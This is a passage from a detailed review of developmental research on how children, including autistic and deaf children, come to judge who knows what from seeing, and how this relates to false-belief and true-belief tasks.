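Baron-Cohen and Goodhart (1994), in *The ‘seeing‐leads‐to‐knowing’ deficit in autism*, gave Pratt and Bryant's choice task to 12 autistic adolescents and 12 adolescents with intellectual disabilities. Two earlier studies had found that autistic children did poorly at judging who knew what, but had compared them with children of much higher verbal ability. This time the groups were similar in age and verbal ability. For each of five boxes, one doll lifted the box and the other opened it and looked inside. The participant then said which doll knew what was inside. A third of the autistic group got all five right, compared with three-quarters of the other group.

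Baron-Cohen's *Cognitive neuroscience of autism* (2000) says that autistic children perform "at chance" on this task and that other children pass it at three to four years old. This description cannot fit everyone in the 1994 study. Four of the 12 autistic participants got all five right, which someone who guesses has a 1 in 32 chance of doing.

The group difference was also less certain than reported. Lind and Bowler (2010), in *Impaired performance on see-know tasks amongst children with autism*, noticed that nine of the comparison group passed according to one of the 1994 tables, but eight according to another. Baron-Cohen and Goodhart had reported that a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. When Lind and Bowler recalculated the probability, they got 5% with one table and 11% with the other. They suspected that the difference was real but that the study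 was too small to establish it.

They repeated the task with 40 autistic children and 40 comparison children. The children's average age was about ten and a half, and their average vocabulary was typical of a child nearly seven. They added a control task in which children drew simple conclusions about bodily states. In one story, Fiona makes a snowman while John reads by the fire, and the child says who gets cold. The child has to remember what someone did and infer something nobody can see, but doesn't have to think about what anyone knows.

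The autistic children did worse on both tasks. On the knowledge task, 60% of them passed, compared with 90% of the comparison children. On the control task, 73% of the autistic children and 93% of the comparison children passed. Lind and Bowler then excluded everyone who had failed the control task. Among the remaining children, 21 of 29 autistic children (72%) and 35 of 37 comparison children (95%) passed the knowledge task. A child needed only four correct answers out of five to pass, so someone who guessed would pass nearly one time in five.

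Compared with the 1994 study, this result is better evidence that autistic children, on average, have some specific difficulty judging knowledge from looking. But most of them passed, so it does not support the stronger claim that autistic people don't understand the connection between seeing and knowing. In a 1997 study, Kazak, Collis and Lewis found no difference between autistic and comparison children in judging whether someone knew or had guessed what was in a box. Lind and Bowler give this result little weight because no group did better than chance.

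### The access rule

Friedman and colleagues examined the idea that children follow fixed rules about who knows what. The access rule is that people know what they have seen or been told. The no-access rule is that people do not know what they have neither seen nor been told. A child who followed both rules strictly would say that someone who had worked something out from other evidence did not know it.

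The rules matter in a debate about how children understand minds. According to the "theory-theory", children have something like a scientific theory of the mind, with general laws that connect perception, knowledge and action. If children's answers follow a law even in cases where it doesn't hold, this suggests that they are using that law.

The main evidence for the no-access rule comes from a 1987 study by Beate Sodian and Wimmer. A person sees a clear container of balls that are all the same colour, hears that the experimenter will put one in a bag, and leaves before the ball is moved. She can easily infer the colour of the ball in the bag, but children under six say she does not know it. They can work out the colour themselves when they are in her position.

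In a similar task from 1988, children make the opposite mistake. Without seeing where the chocolate is, a person hears that it is in the red drawer, but the cupboard has two red drawers. Until about age six, children say that this person knows where the chocolate is.

Friedman and colleagues argue that the rules cannot explain both mistakes. In each task, the person does not see the object go into its hiding place but hears something about it. If this counts as being told, children should attribute knowledge in both tasks, and if it doesn't, they should attribute ignorance in both. Friedman and colleagues think instead that children have trouble judging how much a message reveals. A defender of the rules could reply that the person in the chocolate task hears a direct, though ambiguous, answer to the question, while nobody tells the person in the ball task what colour the ball is.

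Language may explain part of children's difficulty with inference. English speakers can use "I saw that" to report a conclusion from visible evidence, as when someone who sees wet pavement says "I saw that it had rained." Davis and Landau found in *What counts as seeing?* that children aged four to six do not recognise this use, even when the context strongly suggests it.

Friedman and colleagues' own experiments test the access rule more directly. In the first, 72 children aged three to five watched a puppet see a toy go under one box and then move to another. The puppet left the room and came back, and nothing moved while it was away, so by the access rule it knew where the toy was. Yet of the 29 children who had passed a false-belief task and remembered where the toys were, 15 said that the puppet did not know. They gave the same answer in two other stories, where it was correct. Only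 six judged the puppet correctly in all three stories. Some psychologists think such errors come from a further rule, that ignorant people act wrongly.

The access rule might still hold if children count any absence as a lack of access, even when the person misses nothing. But the rules would then conflict, because the puppet saw the toy move, which implies that it knows where the toy is, and was also out of the room, which implies that it does not. Friedman and colleagues suggest that children follow whichever rule fits the most noticeable part of the story. In a second experiment, they asked some children where the puppet would look only once it had come back, and asked others while it was still away, when they expected children to be more likely to notice that it had watched the toy move. Among children who passed a false-belief task, 9 of 11 answered wrongly when asked after the puppet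 came back, and 8 of 15 did so when asked while it was away. The difference is in the direction they predicted, but it is too small to be reliable with so few children.

They conclude that such children have no coherent theory connecting perception with knowledge, because a coherent theory would not contain contradictory rules. This is a good argument against the version of the theory-theory in which children define seeing and knowing in relation to each other, but children might still use "seeing leads to knowing" as a rule of thumb and sometimes let other features of a story override it.

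### What each sense can reveal

What someone learns about an object depends on how they examine it. A person can see a toy's colour, but may have to squeeze it to find out whether it is soft, or lift it to find out how heavy it is. In several studies from the 1990s, one puppet looked at an object and another felt it, and children had to say which puppet knew, for example, that it was wet. Three-year-olds and many four-year-olds scored near chance.

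*Preschool Children's Difficulty Understanding the Types of Information* (O'Neill and Chong, 2001) showed that three-year-olds often can't say how they themselves have just found something out. In the first study, 20 three-year-olds and 20 four-year-olds made five discoveries, each through a different sense. For example, they looked into a narrow bag to learn the colour of a ball and dipped their fingers into a toy swimming pool to learn whether the water was cold. The experimenter then asked them to show how they had found out. With correct words counted as well as actions, three-year-olds succeeded 62% of the time and four-year-olds 94%. Some children sniffed the pool to show how they had found out that the water was cold.

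In the second study, each of five Mr. Potato Head toys had a single sense organ, and children were asked which one could make a particular discovery. Three-year-olds were right 25% of the time and four-year-olds 50%; guessing would give 20%. When asked which toy could find out that a piggy bank was heavy, none of the ten three-year-olds chose the one with hands. Yet the children almost never made a mistake when asked which toy could see, hear, smell, touch or taste, so they knew what eyes and hands do but not what people can find out with them. O'Neill and Chong acknowledge that having five toys on the table may also have distracted the children.

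Children show more understanding when they have to find something out than when they have to explain how they know it. In *Children's working understanding of the knowledge gained from seeing and feeling* (Robinson, Haigh and Pendle, 2008), an experimenter placed a toy slightly out of reach and asked children of about four which of two toys it was. Some pairs differed only in colour and others only in hardness. Children touched the toy on 82% of trials when they needed to feel it, and on 29% when a look was enough. Other children of the same age saw and felt each toy, then had to say how they knew which one it was. They gave the right source only a little over a third of the time.

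Children aged about three to five can often tell whether they have found out enough, but they have more difficulty predicting which sense will give them the answer. In a further experiment, Robinson and colleagues hid a toy in a tunnel, and children could either lift a curtain to see it or reach in to feel it. Only 5 of 50 three- and four-year-olds made the useful choice first on both trials, compared with 18 of 50 children aged about five. Choosing at random would have produced about 12 in each group.

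### Seeing part of an object

Young children also overestimate how much a person can learn from a partial view. Taylor (1988), in *Conceptual perspective taking*, asked children what a newcomer would know about an object after seeing only part of it. Children of about four to six tended to say the newcomer would know what the object was, even if the visible part could have belonged to almost anything. Children understood only after about age six that someone could see the same part they did and still be unable to identify the object.

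Even four-year-olds often realised that someone who saw a small, nondescript part of a hidden picture of a rabbit would not know that the rabbit was jumping or that it had a brother. So a tendency to assume that others know whatever they themselves know cannot fully explain why children thought this person would know the picture showed a rabbit. They seem to have believed that a glimpse of an object was enough to identify it, but not to learn everything else about it.

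Four-year-olds did better after training designed to show them that the same information can have several interpretations, so teaching can reduce at least part of the difficulty. In other studies that Robinson and colleagues review, children keep treating ambiguous information as sufficient until they are seven or eight.

The access rule does not help with partial views, because it does not specify how much someone has to see. A child can correctly judge that the newcomer saw the object, apply the rule, and wrongly conclude that the newcomer knows what it is.

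### What children infer from how long someone looks

How much a person learns also depends on how long they look. In *Six-Year-Olds Use an Intuitive Theory of Attention to Infer What Others See*, Zhang, Berke and Jara-Ettinger (2025) tested whether children consider this. By six, children expected people to need longer to look at more objects. They also thought that people who looked at something longer were more likely to have an accurate idea of it and to want it.

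In an earlier version of the second experiment, two people peeked into the same box, one for a second and a half and the other for five seconds, and then disagreed about what was inside. One said an apple, for example, and the other a peach. Five- and six-year-olds believed the person who had looked longer 69% of the time. In an early version of the first experiment, they had to say which person had seen the more interesting set of objects. They chose the person who had looked longer 66% of the time when one box held many objects and the other held one, but did no better than guessing when the sets differed in complexity or variety.

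These children can therefore distinguish between people who have all had access, though not very reliably. If they used only the access rule, they would treat every look as giving the same knowledge.

### What "by around three" is true of

The evidence that children link seeing with knowing by around three is strongest for their own knowledge. In most of the studies here, at least half of three-year-olds could say whether they themselves knew what was in a box. They did this most reliably when they had seen the object or had no idea what it was. But saying whether they know may only require them to notice whether an answer comes to mind.

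The evidence suggests that children learn to make these judgments about another person later, usually between three and a half and four and a half, though some succeed earlier. In experiments by Wimmer, Ruffman, Pillow, Pratt, Gonzales and their colleagues, seven groups of three-year-olds answered yes-or-no questions about someone who had looked and someone who had not. In five of those groups, fewer than half the children passed. The two exceptions were Pillow's group, whose scoring hid the difference between judgments about oneself and about others, and Pratt and Bryant's, whose warm-up may have helped. More than half the children passed in every group of four-year-olds.

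The kind of response a study measures also matters. In a 2008 study by Liszkowski, Carpenter and Tomasello, one-year-olds watched an adult search for an object and pointed it out more often if the adult had not seen where it was. Lind and Bowler think infants may detect whether someone has the information without having a concept of knowledge. Pointing at age one and answering questions at age four may therefore draw on different abilities, so success on one task does not show when the ability behind the other develops.

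Even four-year-olds make this inference reliably only when a single clear look at a whole object is enough to answer the question. Many who can correctly say whether Polly knows what is in the drawer would get a similar question wrong if asked whether someone who felt a toy knows its colour.

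## Whether children understand ignorance before false belief

A child who can say that someone doesn't know something may still be wrong about what that person believes. At around four, some children who hear a story like Sally's say that the character doesn't know where the chocolate is, but then predict that the character will look where it actually is.

Hogrefe, Wimmer and Perner (1986) examined this mismatch in *Ignorance versus False Belief*. They asked children about a person who had not seen something crucial, such as the unexpected contents of a familiar box. The children had to say whether the person knew what was in the box and what the person thought was in it. More children answered the question about knowledge correctly, and the researchers concluded that children understand ignorance before false belief. Both questions concern the same person in the same situation, so they can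 be compared more closely than the Polly task and the Sally-Anne story.

### How large the gap is

Wellman and Liu (2004), in *Scaling of theory-of-mind tasks*, combined 22 comparisons between the percentage of children who passed an ignorance question and the percentage who passed a false-belief question. The percentage was higher for ignorance by an average of 15 points (95% confidence interval 7 to 23), with more reliable results given more weight. The individual differences ranged from −19 to 44 points, so in some studies children did better on false belief.

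Wellman and Liu then gave their own set of tasks to 75 children aged just under three to six and a half. Five of them formed a scale. The first task tests whether a child realises that someone else may want a different snack. In the second, on diverse beliefs, the child guesses whether a lost cat is in the bushes or the garage, hears that Linda thinks it is in the other place, and predicts where Linda will look. The third and fourth are the drawer and Band-Aid tasks, and the fifth is about a boy who hides how he feels.

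In a Guttman scale, anyone who passes a harder test also passes all the easier ones. Five pass-or-fail tasks can produce 32 patterns of results, but only six fit the scale.

| Tasks passed | Diverse desires | Diverse beliefs | Knowledge access | Contents false belief | Hidden emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| 1 | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| 2 | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
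| 3 | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| 4 | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| 5 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| **Children who passed** | 95% | 84% | 73% | 59% | 32% |

The results of 60 of the 75 children, or 80%, fitted one of these patterns exactly. But the tasks differ so much in difficulty that, given the pass rates in the table, about 58% of children would have fitted a pattern even if passing one task had made no difference to their chances on the others.

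The scale does not show that three-year-olds can typically judge knowledge access, though researchers sometimes cite it as evidence that children can do so by that age. The 73% pass rate is an average over children as old as six and a half, and few of the 25 three-year-olds showed any of the three patterns that include passing knowledge access. Some of those whose results did not fit the scale may also have passed it. In the earlier experiments on looking and knowing, most groups of three-year-olds also did poorly when judging other people.

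### Perner's objection

Perner, who had worked on the 1986 study, raised a problem with comparing the two pass rates. A child who doesn't understand the ignorance question can guess "yes" or "no" and will be right half the time. A child who doesn't understand false belief usually names the place where the object really is, which is always wrong. The pass rate would therefore be higher for ignorance even if each child came to understand ignorance and false belief on the same day.

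Suppose that in a group of 100 children, some understand both ignorance and false belief, and the rest understand neither. The children who understand neither all guess on questions about ignorance and give the real location on questions about false belief.

| Children who understand both | Pass ignorance | Pass false belief | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| 70 | 85 | 70 | 15 |
| 90 | 95 | 90 | 5 |

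The middle row reproduces the average gap in the meta-analysis without any child understanding ignorance first.

One possible reply is that children who don't understand ignorance don't guess either. If they assume that others know whatever they do, they will always say that Polly knows what is in the drawer, and both questions will have a baseline of zero. Most of the three-year-olds who failed Schmidt and Pyers's task said that both adults knew. The three-year-olds who failed in Gonzales's first study were less uniform. They made three main kinds of error, and about 30% of those who made one of them still said, correctly, that the doll did not know what was in the box it had not looked into. The baseline on an ignorance question may therefore lie between zero and a half.

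Even a baseline of 30% would be enough to explain the result from Wellman and Liu's scale, where 59% of children passed false belief and 73% passed knowledge access. If 30% of the children who failed false belief had passed knowledge access without understanding it, the pass rate for knowledge access would have been 71%. With a baseline of 50%, it would have been about 80%.

Another reply is that the baseline for the drawer task is 25%, because a child must also correctly answer a control question about whether Polly has seen inside the drawer. That figure assumes the child guesses on both questions. But the experimenter has just told the child that Polly has never seen inside, so the child can easily answer the control question from memory.

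The scale's good fit doesn't rule out guessing either. If children guessed on knowledge access, their results would not fit the scale mainly when they had failed diverse beliefs but passed knowledge access by chance. Since 16% of children failed diverse beliefs, this would happen to about 8% of the sample, which is less than the 20% whose results did not fit.

### Giving both questions the same odds

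A better way to answer Perner is to make both questions equally easy to answer correctly by guessing. *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind* (Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues, 2021) did this with 40 children aged four and a half to five and a half, although its main purpose was to test a different explanation of the gap.

In one story, a doll called Anna puts her toy in one box, takes it out to play, puts it in a second box and leaves. Her father then moves it to a third box. The experimenter asks whether Anna will know that the toy is in the third box, and then whether she will think it is in the first or the second. Each question has two possible answers, and the second question leaves out the toy's real location. The children also heard a story about a candy box and one about a sponge painted to look like a rock.

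| | Ignorance questions | Belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average correct per question | 93% | 64% |
| Correct on all three | 80% | 33% |

Fabricius and colleagues describe the gap in the second row, .47, as more than three times the average of .15 in the earlier studies. But their figure counts only children who answered all three questions correctly, which magnifies a difference in accuracy. The gap per question, .29, is a fairer comparison and is still about twice the earlier average. The result comes from one small group of children, and Fabricius and colleagues say it needs replicating.

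If these children had understood ignorance and false belief equally well and merely guessed when unsure, there should have been little or no gap between their scores. The study is therefore the best evidence here against Perner's explanation, but it has two weaknesses. First, the right answer to every ignorance question was "no", so a child who habitually said "no" would have scored 100% on these questions and gained no advantage on the belief questions. Second, children answered the belief question with the real location 12% of the time, even though the experimenter had not offered it, so their knowledge of the real location still influenced some answers.

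Fabricius and colleagues think children first learn that people who don't see something don't know it, and soon afterwards that people who don't know something get it wrong. The second rule is enough to pass a standard false-belief task, which 78% of these children did, but on this account children only understand false belief years later. The gap of .15 in the older studies would then reflect the short delay between learning the two rules, not a delay between understanding ignorance and understanding false belief. *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* (2026) disputes this account.

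A fairer test of whether children understand ignorance before false belief would also include ignorance questions to which the answer is "yes, she knows". By that standard, Gonzales's estimate of 46 months for judging a doll's knowledge is about the age at which many children begin to pass the usual false-belief task. Children probably learn to say "she doesn't know" before they can say what she wrongly thinks, but there is much weaker evidence that they can tell who knows from who doesn't before they pass a false-belief task.

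### Following the same children over time

Wellman and Liu tested each child only once. Even if older children pass more tasks than younger ones, this does not show that each child acquires the abilities in order of difficulty, because averages could hide children who acquire them in a different order.

Wellman, Fang and Peterson (2011) therefore tested 92 children repeatedly with the scale, including preschoolers in the United States and China and deaf children of hearing parents. Individual children generally progressed in the order that the one-off tests had suggested, including in China, where that order is different. This removes a serious doubt about the earlier data, because claims about development require evidence from testing the same children over time.

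Repeated testing does less to answer Perner's objection. A child who guesses on the ignorance task and always gives the object's real location on the false-belief task will tend to pass the ignorance task at an earlier visit, whatever the child understands. Researchers can detect this guessing only if they look for children who pass the ignorance task at one visit and fail it at the next, since a lucky guess will often not be repeated.

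### China, Iran and Turkey

Wellman, Fang and colleagues (2006), in *Scaling of Theory-of-Mind Understandings in Chinese Children*, compared 140 children in Beijing with 135 in the United States and Australia. The Chinese children found knowledge access easier than diverse beliefs, while the order was reversed for the American and Australian children. Both groups found false belief harder than either.

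Shahaeian, Peterson and colleagues (2011) repeated the comparison in Iran, where they expected to find the Chinese order, and did. In *Culture and the sequence of steps in theory of mind development*, they report that Iranian and Australian children mastered the scale at similar rates overall but took these two steps in opposite orders. They connect the Iranian order with a collectivist culture that emphasises respect for parents, avoiding disputes and acquiring knowledge. Children who hear a lot about who knows things and little about differences of opinion might well learn about knowledge first. The successful prediction supports this explanation, but countries differ in many other ways.

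Turkish children also pass knowledge access first. Haskaraca and Ilgaz (2024), in *Culturally constituted universals*, draw attention to the evidence behind a belief. In the diverse-beliefs task, neither the child nor Linda has any evidence about where the cat is. A child who thinks beliefs need a basis might find Linda's opinion puzzling even if they know that people can disagree. If so, part of the cultural difference may come from the cat story rather than from how children understand belief in general.

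These results concern the order of the two middle steps. They do not show any country where children typically pass false belief before knowledge access. This agreement across countries may seem stronger evidence than it is that children understand ignorance first, because experimenters used much the same questions everywhere. If the ignorance question is easier to guess, it is easier in both Melbourne and Tehran, so guessing could produce the same order in both.

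### Deaf and autistic children

The order could simply reflect how much memory or concentration each task needs. Children who reach the same steps much later help to test this, because a ten-year-old has a far better memory than a four-year-old. Peterson, Wellman and Liu (2005) gave the scale to 145 children aged three to thirteen in *Steps in theory-of-mind development for children with deafness or autism*. Some of the deaf children had deaf parents and had signed from birth. Others had hearing parents who did not sign, and learned to sign late.

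The late signers were about ten years old on average and the autistic children about nine, compared with four and a half for the typically developing preschoolers. Both older groups were well behind for their age, but all three groups found diverse beliefs easier than knowledge access, and knowledge access easier than false belief. The autistic children differed from the usual order only in finding false belief harder than hidden emotion.

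If children understood false belief later than knowledge access only because it requires more memory, the gap should largely have disappeared by age nine or ten. Language is harder to rule out as an explanation. A question about what Peter thinks is in the box is grammatically more complicated than one about whether Polly knows what is in the drawer, and late signers have had fewer years to learn such sentences.

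*Theory of Mind and Reading Comprehension in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Signing Children* reports that Swedish deaf and hard-of-hearing children who sign followed the usual course of development overall, but about as many passed the diverse beliefs task as the knowledge access task. As in the comparisons between countries, the order of the middle steps varies more than the position of false belief.

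### Is judging ignorance part of understanding false belief?

Even if children do judge ignorance before false belief, judging ignorance need not be part of understanding false belief. Asakura and Inui (2016), in *A Bayesian Framework for False Belief Reasoning in Children*, built a mathematical model that treats it as part of that understanding.

Asakura and Inui's model concerns the Band-Aid task, in which the child knows that there is a toy pig in the box and must say what Peter thinks is there. To answer correctly, the child must set aside their own belief, with probability π_B, and register that Peter has not seen inside, with probability π_V. A child who fails at either attributes their own belief to Peter and answers "a pig". Asakura and Inui take π_B to be the pass rate on the diverse-beliefs task and π_V the pass rate on the knowledge-access task.

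The model also allows for two rare mistakes. With probability δ the child loses track of what is in the box, and with probability ε the child supposes that Peter expects something other than Band-Aids. The probability of a correct answer about Peter's false belief is then

π_FB = π_B π_V (1 − ε) + (1 − π_B π_V) δ.

When δ and ε are close to zero, this is roughly π_B × π_V. In Wellman and Liu's sample, this product is .84 × .73 = .61, and the pass rate for false belief was .59. Asakura and Inui report similarly close fits for children in Australia, Iran, China and Japan, and for deaf and autistic children. The two factors are interchangeable, so the prediction doesn't depend on which ability children acquire first. This explains how Chinese and American children could take the middle steps in opposite orders and still come to understand false belief at a similar point.

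The close fits are weaker evidence than they look. The full model has four adjustable quantities and only three pass rates to match in each group, although Asakura and Inui assume in advance that δ and ε are small. The model also multiplies the two rates, which assumes that success on one task is independent of success on the other. On a perfect Guttman scale, everyone who passes knowledge access also passes diverse beliefs, so 73% of Wellman and Liu's children would have passed both. Only 59% passed false belief, so some children would have had both supposed components and still failed. Those children either were missing something else or had passed one of the easier tasks without understanding it.

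A more direct test is to look for children who understand false belief but cannot judge ignorance. If judging ignorance is part of understanding false belief, such children should appear only because of occasional slips. In Fabricius and colleagues' study, 13 children answered all three belief questions correctly, and at least 12 of them also answered every ignorance question correctly. But 80% of the whole sample answered every ignorance question correctly, so about 10 of the 13 would be expected to do so even if the two abilities were unrelated.

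The experiments by Friedman and colleagues are evidence against children understanding ignorance first, since about half the children who had passed a false-belief task misjudged what the puppet knew. A child can evidently pass a false-belief task without reliably judging who knows what, though passing may not mean that the child really understands false belief.

A similar question is whether a child could, conversely, have a concept of knowledge but not of belief. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, show that this combination is at least coherent. They removed the statement for "thinks" from a programming language for modelling how people reason about minds, leaving the simpler statement for "knows". Programs in the reduced language could still describe many social situations, but in the candy-box task they could only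 predict, as three-year-olds do, that a friend would expect what was really in the box. This does not show that three-year-olds reason in the same way, because the reduced language was designed to be unable to represent false beliefs.

### Does judging ignorance help children understand false belief?

If children always reach one stage before another, that is poor evidence that the first causes the second. Children learn to walk before they read, for example, but walking doesn't teach them to read. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reviews the evidence and says the sequence is generally accepted, but that it is still uncertain whether each stage is necessary for the next.

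In an experiment by Rhodes and Wellman (2013), children watched people act on false beliefs over repeated sessions. As Asakura and Inui describe the results, children who already understood knowledge access well reliably came to understand false belief, while those who did not understand it well did not make the same progress. We would expect this if knowing who has seen what helps a child make sense of someone looking in the wrong place. A child who thinks everyone knows where the chocolate is would find such a search strange.

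However, the experimenters did not control which children already understood knowledge access at the start. The children who did may also have had better language or attention, which could have helped them learn from what they watched. The experiment therefore supports the idea that understanding knowledge access makes children ready to learn about false belief, but it cannot separate this effect from that of general maturity.

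In a 1996 training study, Slaughter and Gopnik randomly assigned three- and four-year-olds who had failed a false-belief test to training on either desire and perception or an unrelated number task. The children trained on desire and perception later did better on false belief. This is evidence that learning about simpler mental states can help, but it does not show that perception made the difference, because the training also covered desire. The children also did not practise inferring what someone knows from what they have seen. To isolate that inference, the training would have to cover only who knows what is in a box, with nothing about beliefs or mistaken searches.

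Long-term studies starting in infancy have not found the connection either. Poulin-Dubois, Azar and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the stability of theory of mind*, gave 18-month-olds tasks designed to measure whether they took account of what another person knew, then gave the same children Wellman and Liu's scale at age five. The children's later scores were not predicted by their performance on these early tasks or on false-belief tasks designed for infants.

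This result is evidence against the idea that the scale measures an ability that infants already have in a simpler form. It is much weaker evidence on whether learning to judge ignorance at three and a half helps a child understand false belief at four, since infants' responses and older children's answers may draw on different abilities. A more relevant study would follow children through the year in which most of them learn to answer both kinds of question. It would test whether early success on knowledge-access questions predicts later gains on false-belief questions better than the reverse, after controlling for age and language.

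## Perceptual access reasoning and children's failures on true-belief tasks

In a true-belief task, the person in the story has the facts right. For example, Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and watches his mother move it to another one, and the experimenter asks the child where Maxi will look for it. Psychologists mostly used such tasks to check that three-year-olds who failed a false-belief task could follow the story. Hedger and Fabricius (2011) explain in *True Belief Belies False Belief* that psychologists saw little other use for the task because a correct answer is ambiguous. A child can get it right by thinking about Maxi's belief, or simply by naming where the chocolate is.

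Few researchers gave true-belief tasks to older children, who seemed certain to pass. Those who tested them found that many children began to fail these tasks at about four, just as they began to pass false-belief tasks. These children said that Maxi would look in the empty cupboard. So when they correctly say in a false-belief task that Sally will look in her basket, their reason may have nothing to do with what she believes.

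### How success changes with age

In *True or False*, Fabricius, Boyer and colleagues (2010) tested 188 children in three studies. In one story, a character puts an object in a box and leaves. Someone else takes it out and puts it back in the same box, so the character's belief about where it is remains true even though they didn't see this happen. In another task, children watched an experimenter take a pencil out of an M&M's bag and pour in real M&M's. Many five-year-olds said that a person who had not looked in the bag would think it held a pencil.

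Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy (2017), in *Children's difficulty with true belief tasks*, tested 171 people, from three-year-olds to adults. In their standard story, the character leaves and comes back before the object moves, and so sees the move. The 2021 monograph by Fabricius and colleagues lists children's scores on both stories.

| Age | Object taken out and put back (2010) | Character sees the move (2017) |
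|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 67% |
| 3½ | – | 64% |
| 4 | 54% | 21% |
| 5 | 79% | 22% |
| 6 | 86% | 15% |
| 8 | – | 40% |
| 10 | – | 83% |

Both columns are U-shaped, but the 2010 scores dip only at age four, and only to about chance. In the 2017 study, children from four to six scored well below chance, so they must have had some reason to choose the empty box. Each 2017 figure comes from only 9 to 14 children, but a second version of the task, about objects with two identities, gave a similar curve.

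In the 2017 study, success on the false-belief task rose with age. Children who did well on false belief tended to do badly on true belief (a correlation of −0.42), and this relationship remained after the researchers controlled for age and language.

### Two rules that could produce both results

Fabricius's explanation is that children of about four to six use perceptual access reasoning, which consists of two rules:

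1. People know what they perceive, and do not know what they do not perceive.
2. People who know something act correctly, and people who do not know it act incorrectly.

According to the theory, children apply these rules only to the present situation. They do not attribute memories to people, so when someone leaves and comes back, they judge again, using only what that person can perceive now. They also do not understand that an ignorant person may guess correctly. The theory holds that before about age four, children expect people to look wherever the object really is, and that they begin to reason about beliefs only at age six or later.

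Three stories show how these ways of reasoning differ.

| Story | Naming the real place | Perceptual access reasoning | Reasoning about belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chocolate moves from A to B while Maxi is away | B (wrong) | A (right) | A (right) |
| Maxi sees it move from A to B, and it moves to C while he is away | C (wrong) | A or B | B (right) |
| Maxi sees it move from A to B, leaves and returns | B (right) | A (wrong) | B (right) |

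In the first story, a child using the rules notices that Maxi cannot see the chocolate in B when he returns. The child infers that Maxi does not know it is there and will therefore look in the wrong place. Since A is the only wrong place, the child answers correctly without considering what Maxi believes.

Adding a third hiding place removes this coincidence. The child still concludes that Maxi will look in the wrong place, but A and B are both wrong, and the rules give the child no reason to choose the place where Maxi last saw the chocolate.

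When Maxi sees the chocolate moved from A to B, leaves and returns, a child who follows these rules makes an error. Maxi cannot see into B when he returns, so the child concludes that he does not know the chocolate is there and will look in A.

### What children do with three hiding places

The two-place story cannot distinguish between the accounts, and most of the five-year-olds in the monograph passed it, as expected. The three-place results are harder to interpret.

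In 2003, Perner and Horn found that 32 of the 33 four-and-a-half-year-olds who avoided the real location (97%) chose the place where the character believed the object to be. Fabricius and colleagues repeated the task in seven small studies, varying details such as who moved the object. With Perner and Horn's children included, 64% of those who avoided the real location chose the believed one, and the rate ranged from 7% to 100% between studies. Most of this variation was associated with the order in which the object was put in the three places.

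| Order of hiding places | Chose the believed place, among children who avoided the real one |
|---|---|
| Believed, irrelevant, real | 61 of 68 (90%) |
| Irrelevant, believed, real | 27 of 70 (39%) |

The children seem to have favoured the place where the object started. If they had reasoned about belief, they should have chosen the believed place in both orders. If they had picked an empty place at random, they should have chosen the believed place about half the time in both. Fabricius and colleagues suggest that children favoured the starting place because the question asked where the character would look *first*. In their study of ignorance and false belief, the experimenter asked where Anna would *think* her toy was, and 65% of children chose correctly even though the toy had started in the irrelevant box, but those children were also slightly older.

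The Band-Aid task avoids this problem. In the three-option version, the experimenter swaps the unexpected object for another before asking what a newcomer will think is inside. Among the children who did not name the real contents, only 52% said Band-Aids. The rest named the object the experimenter had removed, which the newcomer had no reason to expect.

In *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind*, Pesch, Semenov and Carlson (2020) gave similar tasks to 85 children. The study is not entirely independent of the monograph, which Pesch co-wrote.

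| Task with three options | Age | Believed | Irrelevant | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hiding places | 4 | 29% | 63% | 7% |
| | 5 | 57% | 33% | 9% |
| Familiar box | 4 | 44% | 13% | 41% |
| | 5 | 78% | 4% | 16% |

The hiding-place results may be weaker support for Fabricius than they look, because the object started in the irrelevant place and the question again contained the word "first". With the familiar box, four-year-olds who avoided the real contents chose the believed contents about three times in four. That fits reasoning about belief better than it fits the two rules, although some children may have forgotten the irrelevant object.

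Pesch and colleagues also checked whether a third option overloads children's memory. Adding a fourth option made little difference, and working memory did not predict overall success on the false-belief tasks. But it was related to performance on the three-option box task, so memory may explain some of the errors there.

### What earlier true-belief studies show

Fabricius and colleagues reanalysed the published research on the story in which someone leaves and returns. They found 19 papers with true-belief stories about an object's location, covering 1,324 children in 76 groups or versions of the task. Average success was 87% at age three, 76% at four, 53% at five and 71% at six and over.

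The apparent recovery at six depends partly on what looks like an error. The monograph gives a mean age of 70 months for the six-year-olds in Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy's study, and so counts them as five-year-olds, but Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy give 79 months. If these children are moved to the older group, average success is about 60% at five and 61% at six and over. The averages still show the drop but no longer show the recovery. However, the ten-year-olds in that study did much better than the six-year-olds.

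The details of the stories affected children's success largely as Fabricius's theory predicts. At about four and a half, children succeeded an estimated 94% of the time if the character stayed, or left and had not yet returned, but 78% of the time if the character had left and come back. Reminding children that the character had seen the move brought success close to 100%. According to the theory, a reminder stops children from judging the character's perceptual access afresh.

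The difference between 94% and 78% is much smaller than the rules alone would produce. If all these children had used them, almost all would have failed when the character returned. Some were probably young enough to be naming the real location, but the studies do not show how many. The 78% comes from only five groups.

In the groups that heard neither a reminder nor the word "first", the U-shape appeared only in versions of the story that seemed to prompt perceptual access reasoning. The researchers partly used the same data to decide which versions those were, which weakens the confirmation. The 21 groups that heard "first" without a reminder also showed a U-shape, but 16 of them came from Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy's paper.

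Another study in the monograph tested the second rule more directly. Children heard about someone who had a false belief about where or what an object was, and someone who had no belief about it. A person with no belief can only guess, and may guess correctly, but most children predicted that both people would get it wrong. Fabricius and colleagues caution that this is a single study and needs replicating.

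### Are the questions too easy?

Hannes Rakoczy and his colleagues think four-year-olds understand belief but are confused by the true-belief question. The child, the experimenter and the character have all just watched the object move, so asking where the character will look seems pointless. People also tend to talk about what someone believes when that person might be mistaken. A child who is beginning to notice such conventions may suspect a trick and look for a less obvious answer.

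This would explain why children get worse at one task as they get better at the other. Three-year-olds take the question literally and name the real location. Once children understand belief, they also become more sensitive to why someone might be asking, and they start to misread the easy true-belief question. By about ten, they have heard enough odd questions at school to answer this one correctly.

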